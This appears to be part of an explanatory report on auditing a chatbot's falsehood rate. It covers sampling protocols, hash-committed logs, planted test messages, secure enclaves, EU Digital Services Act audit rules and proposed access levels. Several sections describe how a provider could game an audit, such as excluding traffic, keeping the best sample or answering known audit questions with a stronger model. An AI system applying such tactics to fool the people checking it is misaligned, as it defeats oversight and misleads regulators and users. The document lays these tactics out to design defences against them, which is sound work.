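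| Representative sample of traffic | "In June, 2.9% of checkable answers were false." | "The model never recommends a lethal dose." |
| Expert-written set on one serious topic | "The model gave false answers to 4% of these 500 questions about drug combinations." | "Users get false answers to 4% of their questions about drugs." |
| Adversarially filtered set | "The model gave false answers to 30% of the questions that five older models had missed." | "The model gives false answers 30% of the time." |
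| Prompts that caused earlier failures | "The new model avoids 80% of these known failures." | "Failures have fallen by 80% in use." |

A truthfulness certificate needs a claim of the first kind. The provider can publish results from the other sets beside it, but should not average them with the falsehood rate in real use. Averaging 2.9% and 30% would give about 16%, which isn't the rate for real use or for the hard questions.

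## Who draws the sample and who may see the traffic

A representative sample has to come from the provider's logs, but the provider benefits from a low falsehood rate and controls which conversations an auditor can access. An audit therefore needs rules that limit the provider's influence over the sample, preferably without requiring that outsiders see users' conversations.

### Six ways to tilt a sample

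A provider can lower the measured rate of false answers without falsifying any record. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 checkable answers in a month and 3% are false. The provider makes three exclusions, then draws ten random samples and reports the one with the lowest rate.

| Step | Answers left | False answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checkable answers | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3.0% |
| Leave out conversations with uploaded files | 90,000 | 2,400 | 2.7% |
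| Drop conversations that a privacy filter flags | 80,000 | 1,900 | 2.4% |
| Drop suspected spam | 75,000 | 1,700 | 2.3% |
| Report the best of ten random samples | 2,000 | about 35 | about 1.8% |

The model would pass a 2% limit. The provider could defend each exclusion because files are hard to process, the filter protects users, and spam isn't real use. Reporting the best of ten samples is harder to defend, but each of the ten is a random sample, and an automatic grader can score them all with little effort.

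The provider can also choose a favorable period or prepare for questions it knows are coming. The table lists a check for each of the six choices.

| Choice | How it can lower the rate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Period | The provider picks a month in which its own figures looked good | The auditor picks the dates at random and announces them after they have passed |
| Eligible products | The sample leaves out a weaker free model or a feature that causes errors | The provider publishes message counts for every product, and the certificate names those left out |
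| Privacy filter | The filter drops many medical and legal questions | The auditor's program grades a sample of the dropped conversations inside the provider's systems |
| Spam removal | The rule also catches real users who repeat a difficult request | Both sides fix the rule in advance, and the auditor checks a sample of what it removed |
| Random draw | The provider draws several samples and keeps the best | The auditor controls the draw, after the provider has fixed the list |
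| Advance knowledge | The provider corrects the answers to the chosen questions or uses a stronger model | The provider fixes the model version first, and the auditor compares its answers with those that ordinary accounts receive |

Most of these checks work only if both sides write down the rules before anyone sees a result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this practice, called pre-registration, because it prevents people from adjusting the method to suit preliminary findings.

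### Fixing the log before the draw

Standard cryptography can prevent a provider from choosing conversations after the draw. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. A provider that publishes a file's hash therefore commits itself to the file's contents without revealing them.

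An audit of one month's traffic could proceed as follows:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on the products, filters, model version, grader and sample size.
2. The provider makes an index with one numbered line for every message in the month, including messages it wants to exclude, with the reason. Each line contains a hash of the stored conversation up to that message. The provider adds a secret random string before hashing, so that nobody can identify a short message by guessing its text.
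3. The provider publishes the number of lines and a hash of the whole index.
4. The auditor supplies a random seed, a number from which a public formula calculates which lines to sample.
5. The auditor's program runs inside the provider's systems. It checks the index and each chosen conversation against their hashes, has the model answer, and grades the answers.
6. Only the agreed totals leave, such as the number of questions tested, the number answered falsely and the number excluded for each reason.

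The order of steps 3 and 4 is essential because a provider that knew the seed first could arrange the index so that easy questions fell on the chosen lines. The auditor shouldn't choose the seed freely either, because one who wanted to please the provider could try several seeds. Combining the auditor's number with the result of a public lottery on a date named in advance avoids this.

Suppose the index has 10 million lines and the auditor samples 7,300. If the provider deletes a line after learning the seed, the index no longer matches its published hash. If the provider rewrites a stored conversation, that conversation no longer matches its own hash. If the provider rewrote just one conversation in a thousand, the sample would contain about seven of them, and the chance of containing none would be below 0.1%.

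The provider could still see a bad result, report a technical fault and ask for another run. The auditor should therefore publish every seed used and explain any run that didn't finish.

### Finding traffic that never entered the index

The hashes don't prove that the index was complete. If the provider left out every conversation about medicine before step 3, the index would still match its hash and the draw would still be random.

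An independent count of traffic can show how much might be missing from the index. Suppose the index holds 10 million messages and the model answered 2% of them falsely, but another source indicates that users sent 12 million. The true rate could then be anywhere from 1.7%, if all the missing answers were correct, to 18.3%, if all were false. If the other source indicated 10.1 million messages, the range would be 2.0% to 3.0%.

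Such counts might come from billing records, the company that hosts the servers, or measurements of the provider's computing use. Brundage and colleagues propose tracking computing power to find AI systems that a company hasn't disclosed. These sources count different things, since one message can trigger several calls to a model. They are therefore better for detecting a large gap than a gap of 1%.

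The auditor can also plant messages by having volunteers send questions from ordinary accounts during the month. The provider later has to prove that each one is in the index. If it computed the index's hash by combining the lines' hashes in pairs and repeating this until one hash remained, it can prove that one line among 10 million is present by revealing about 24 hashes. If volunteers plant 300 messages and all of them are in the index, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar messages are missing.

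The planted messages should cover every product and the most sensitive topics, because 300 questions about football wouldn't reveal that the provider had left out medical ones. The provider must not be able to recognize the accounts that send them. Donated chat histories could provide a more natural set of messages to check.

A provider could also pad the index with invented easy questions. A total well above the independent count would reveal the padding, which planted messages can't detect. If the provider replaced real questions with the same number of invented ones, the total would still match the independent count, and only the planted messages could expose the missing questions.

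### When the provider knows the questions

A company that sees an overseer's questions can change what the overseer finds. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on the Meta Ad Library, which lets regulators search for fraudulent advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads that appeared. This made the platform look better to regulators than it did to its users.

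Godinot and colleagues study audits that check whether software making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, favors one group of people over another. A provider can hide unfair treatment by changing a few decisions. In an audit of 400 cases divided equally between two groups, changing only two decisions can hide a difference of one percentage point.

The auditor can include some cases for which it already knows the system's real decision. If the provider changes m of n answers, the auditor has k such check cases, and the provider fails to recognize each with probability q, the chance of catching the provider is

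1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)ᵏ

If the provider changes two of 400 answers, 20 check cases that it can't recognize have about a 10% chance of including at least one changed answer. If the provider had to change 40 answers, the chance would be 88%.

The researchers' method hides the real audit in a larger set of cases, so the provider would have to change more answers to manipulate the audit. The provider answers the whole set and sends the auditor a digest, which serves the same purpose as the hash of the index. The auditor then collects only the answers it needs using private information retrieval, a technique for fetching entries from a database without revealing which ones. One version of the technique also lets the auditor check that the provider hasn't changed any answers since sending the digest.

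This would help less in a truthfulness audit. A provider that wanted to cheat wouldn't need to know which answers would count, because it could send every question to a stronger model or let the usual model reason for longer. A larger set of questions would only increase the provider's computing bill.

Comparing the answers with those from ordinary accounts is a better defense against this. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who relies on a single interface run by the provider can't detect manipulation that meets the required threshold. Such an audit shows only that the interface complies. Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 questions through the audit interface and the same number through ordinary accounts, and finds that 2% of the answers from the interface are false and 5% of those from ordinary accounts. The three-point gap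 has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor can use public or machine-written questions for this comparison, because it is meant to check whether the provider treats the two routes the same, not to estimate the rate of false answers in real use.

Sending questions one at a time also makes cheating harder. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it knows all the questions before answering any. But *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) tested models that make predictions from tables of data, and concluded that a platform with a sufficiently flexible model can always game an audit without losing much accuracy. It recommends letting regulators do more than ask questions and read answers.

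### Secure computing

The protocol also assumes that the provider runs the auditor's program unaltered. The provider can give evidence of this by running the program in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The chip issues a signed statement identifying the program that ran, and the auditor checks that this is the program it supplied.

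Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested this approach using software from the nonprofit OpenMined and Nvidia's H100 chips. The tests let both sides protect their information but involved only small systems that weren't in public use. Godinot and colleagues note that enclaves also require trust in the chip's manufacturer.

A provider could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. One system that Godinot and colleagues review, by Franzese and colleagues (2025), checks a model's fairness on data it receives in actual use. Such proofs need the provider's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing. Neither they nor enclaves solve the problem of an incomplete log, because a program can correctly calculate the falsehood rate of the conversations it receives even if others were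 left out.

### What EU auditors may demand

The EU already requires some providers to open their systems to auditors. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must work.

Under Article 12, the auditor must choose the size and method of any sample "without interference by the audited provider" and make sure the sample is representative. Where relevant, the auditor must consider the whole audited period, changes to the service, personalization, and groups such as minors. The auditor must also justify these choices in the audit report. According to recital 33, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, the aim is to minimize the risk that the auditor would have reached a different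 conclusion by examining everything.

Article 5 requires the provider to grant access to all the data the audit needs, including personal data, and to its staff, computer systems and test environments. This access would cover most of what the protocol requires.

The provider still has some influence. It selects the auditor and signs the contract. Under recital 22, auditors should design their methods without the provider's influence, but they should also base their criteria on benchmarks that the provider uses to monitor itself. If the provider meets a benchmark that the auditor considers too weak, the result is "positive with comments", not "negative".

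The auditor might also never test a chatbot's answers. Under recital 25, auditors of services built on language models should first assess the provider's own controls, then choose tests based on how strong those controls are. If the controls are weak or the assessment is inconclusive, the auditor should combine several methods, such as examining logs and testing the system in a simulated environment. Auditors must always test the controls, but they have to test directly whether the provider meets its obligations only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary.

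Early reports under the law varied widely in how they described sampling. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examined 19 reports from 2023 and compared how platforms had assessed their own risks. Snapchat gave the most detail, reporting daily random samples and a margin of error of five percentage points, which would still be far too wide for a certificate with a 2% limit. YouTube described its samples as "statistically significant" but, like LinkedIn, gave no sample size. Meta mentioned only "continuous testing". The paper also found no universal definition of a representative sample, so a provider and its critics could both claim to be following the rule.

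### ChatGPT's new duties

These rules will soon apply to a chatbot, ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline for meeting the additional duties as four months after notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Under the delegated regulation, the first audited period also starts four months after notification, and the auditor has up to a year from then to complete its report. The first report may therefore not be ready until about January 2028.

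It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. OpenAI declared 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that these are only some of the chatbot's users there and that many answers involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to have separated its functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. If auditors sampled only answers that used search, the sample would have a large coverage error for ChatGPT as a whole.

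The auditor decides whether OpenAI has met each legal obligation, such as assessing and reducing risks to elections or public health, and gives a positive or negative conclusion. The regulation sets no limit for false answers, so OpenAI could in principle receive a positive conclusion whether ChatGPT's falsehood rate is 1% or 5%. An auditor might measure the rate as evidence, but the rules don't require it.

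Researchers outside the audit will have two routes to data. Under one of them, Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study the risks that the law covers or the provider's efforts to reduce them. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. A study of false medical answers might also qualify, but it is not yet clear whether OpenAI would have to provide private conversations for it.

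Researchers without this status can use Article 40(12), which covers data that is publicly accessible on the service. This data is much less useful for a truthfulness audit because most conversations with ChatGPT are private.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The provider's right to choose its auditor weakens the EU's safeguards. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) acknowledges this in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, while welcoming the greater transparency. Under the regulation, providers may not influence auditors through contractual limits or incentives, and should avoid auditors who also do consulting work for them. But an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year still has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

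Brundage and colleagues make the same objection to any audit the company pays for. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't remove the problem, because the auditor may still fear losing future work or access. They recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company, that people wait before moving between auditor and company, and that no single client provide a large part of an auditor's income. Other industries often cap a client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but that may be hard to meet when only a few companies make the most advanced models.

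The two highest levels of assurance in their proposal would require a different source of funding. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from every provider and assign auditors by lot. This would remove the incentive to please a client, but an assigned auditor would still depend on the provider's staff to explain how the logs work.

### Access levels that leave out user traffic

Two 2026 proposals set out how much access outside evaluators should have. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British security think tank RUSI, uses three access levels (ALs), which describe how much of a model an evaluator can see. The last column of the table covers what each would add to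 a truthfulness audit.

| Level | What the outsider gets | Use in a truthfulness audit |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks of questioning several versions of a model, plus company statements | Testing the auditor's own questions |
| AAL-2 | Months of deeper access, with samples of training and testing logs and staff interviews | Repeating the company's tests and confirming that the tested model is the deployed one |
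| AAL-3 | Years of full access and continuous monitoring | Noticing undisclosed products or changes in how the company keeps logs |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers, and surprise inspections | Detecting deliberate removal of conversations |
| AL1 | Questions, answers and basic documentation | Testing the auditor's own questions |
| AL2 | Some internal details, such as the product's standing instructions | Matching the product's settings more closely |
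| AL3 | The model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), training data and full configuration | Matching the settings almost exactly |

Neither proposal lists a sample of users' conversations among the types of access. Brundage and colleagues want tests to cover a representative range of real inputs. Their list includes "system logs", which could be read to include conversations, but they define these as records of events, operations and changes in a system. Every item in the RUSI report's table concerns the model, its data or its equipment. An auditor with AL3 access could therefore examine all of a model's weights without learning what people ask it. Both proposals were designed mainly for questions such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for which an evaluator can write its own tests.

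A truthfulness auditor needs to see the traffic but not the weights. The protocol would assure the auditor that nothing was chosen after the draw, without the years of access that AAL-3 involves. Proving that the log is complete is much harder. At AAL-2, auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they might not notice if it secretly left conversations out.

Stronger assurance also costs more. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, at least $1 million for AAL-2, and several million a year for the two highest levels. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately and that AAL-4 might be ready in late 2027 if investment began soon.

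### The case for restricting access

Providers have good reasons to limit access. Users may have told a chatbot about an illness or a crime without expecting an auditor to read it, and copying conversations to an outside company gives thieves another place to steal them from. Hurel and colleagues, whose report Google supported, describe seven security risks from outside access. Three would apply directly to conversations: accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work ends. The other four mainly concern theft or misuse of the model.

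The best answer to privacy concerns is to run the auditor's program where the conversations are stored, as the protocol does, so that no conversations leave. Both sides can agree in advance on a short list of totals to release and a minimum group size, which limits what small counts reveal.

A few of the auditor's staff could look for grading mistakes by reading several hundred conversations on the provider's premises, under confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues point to similar arrangements in company mergers, where separate "clean teams" examine secret information in controlled rooms. The EU's audit rules give auditors access to personal data when they need it, which shows that privacy can justify safeguards without ruling out access.

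Security is a more serious objection to running an outsider's program, which might contain a flaw or malicious code. The provider can copy the indexed conversations to an isolated machine and inspect the program before the auditor supplies the seed. After the inspection, neither side should be able to change the program. Inspection would be risky for an audit with secret questions, but here the questions come from the provider's own logs, so the provider learns little except how the grader works.

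Providers also worry about trade secrets. Hurel and colleagues report fears that outsiders could leak a model's design or help competitors reconstruct it. A truthfulness audit can avoid most of this risk because the auditor needs only the model's answers. Usage figures can also be valuable to competitors because they show how many customers ask about law, for example, or which topics are growing. The auditor can publish the overall falsehood rate and keep the detailed breakdown by topic confidential, but then readers can't check whether the sample matched real use. A regulator with access to the breakdown could check this independently of the auditor.

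Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may do. A truthfulness auditor could apply this by assuming a high falsehood rate for the withheld traffic. Suppose the provider withholds 10% of its traffic and the model gives false answers to 2% of the rest. If the auditor assumes a 10% rate for the withheld traffic, the reported overall rate becomes 2.8%. A provider whose actual rate on that traffic is below 10% then has a reason to open its logs. If the refusal is justified, the auditor should instead exclude the withheld traffic from the certificate and state what share of use it represents.
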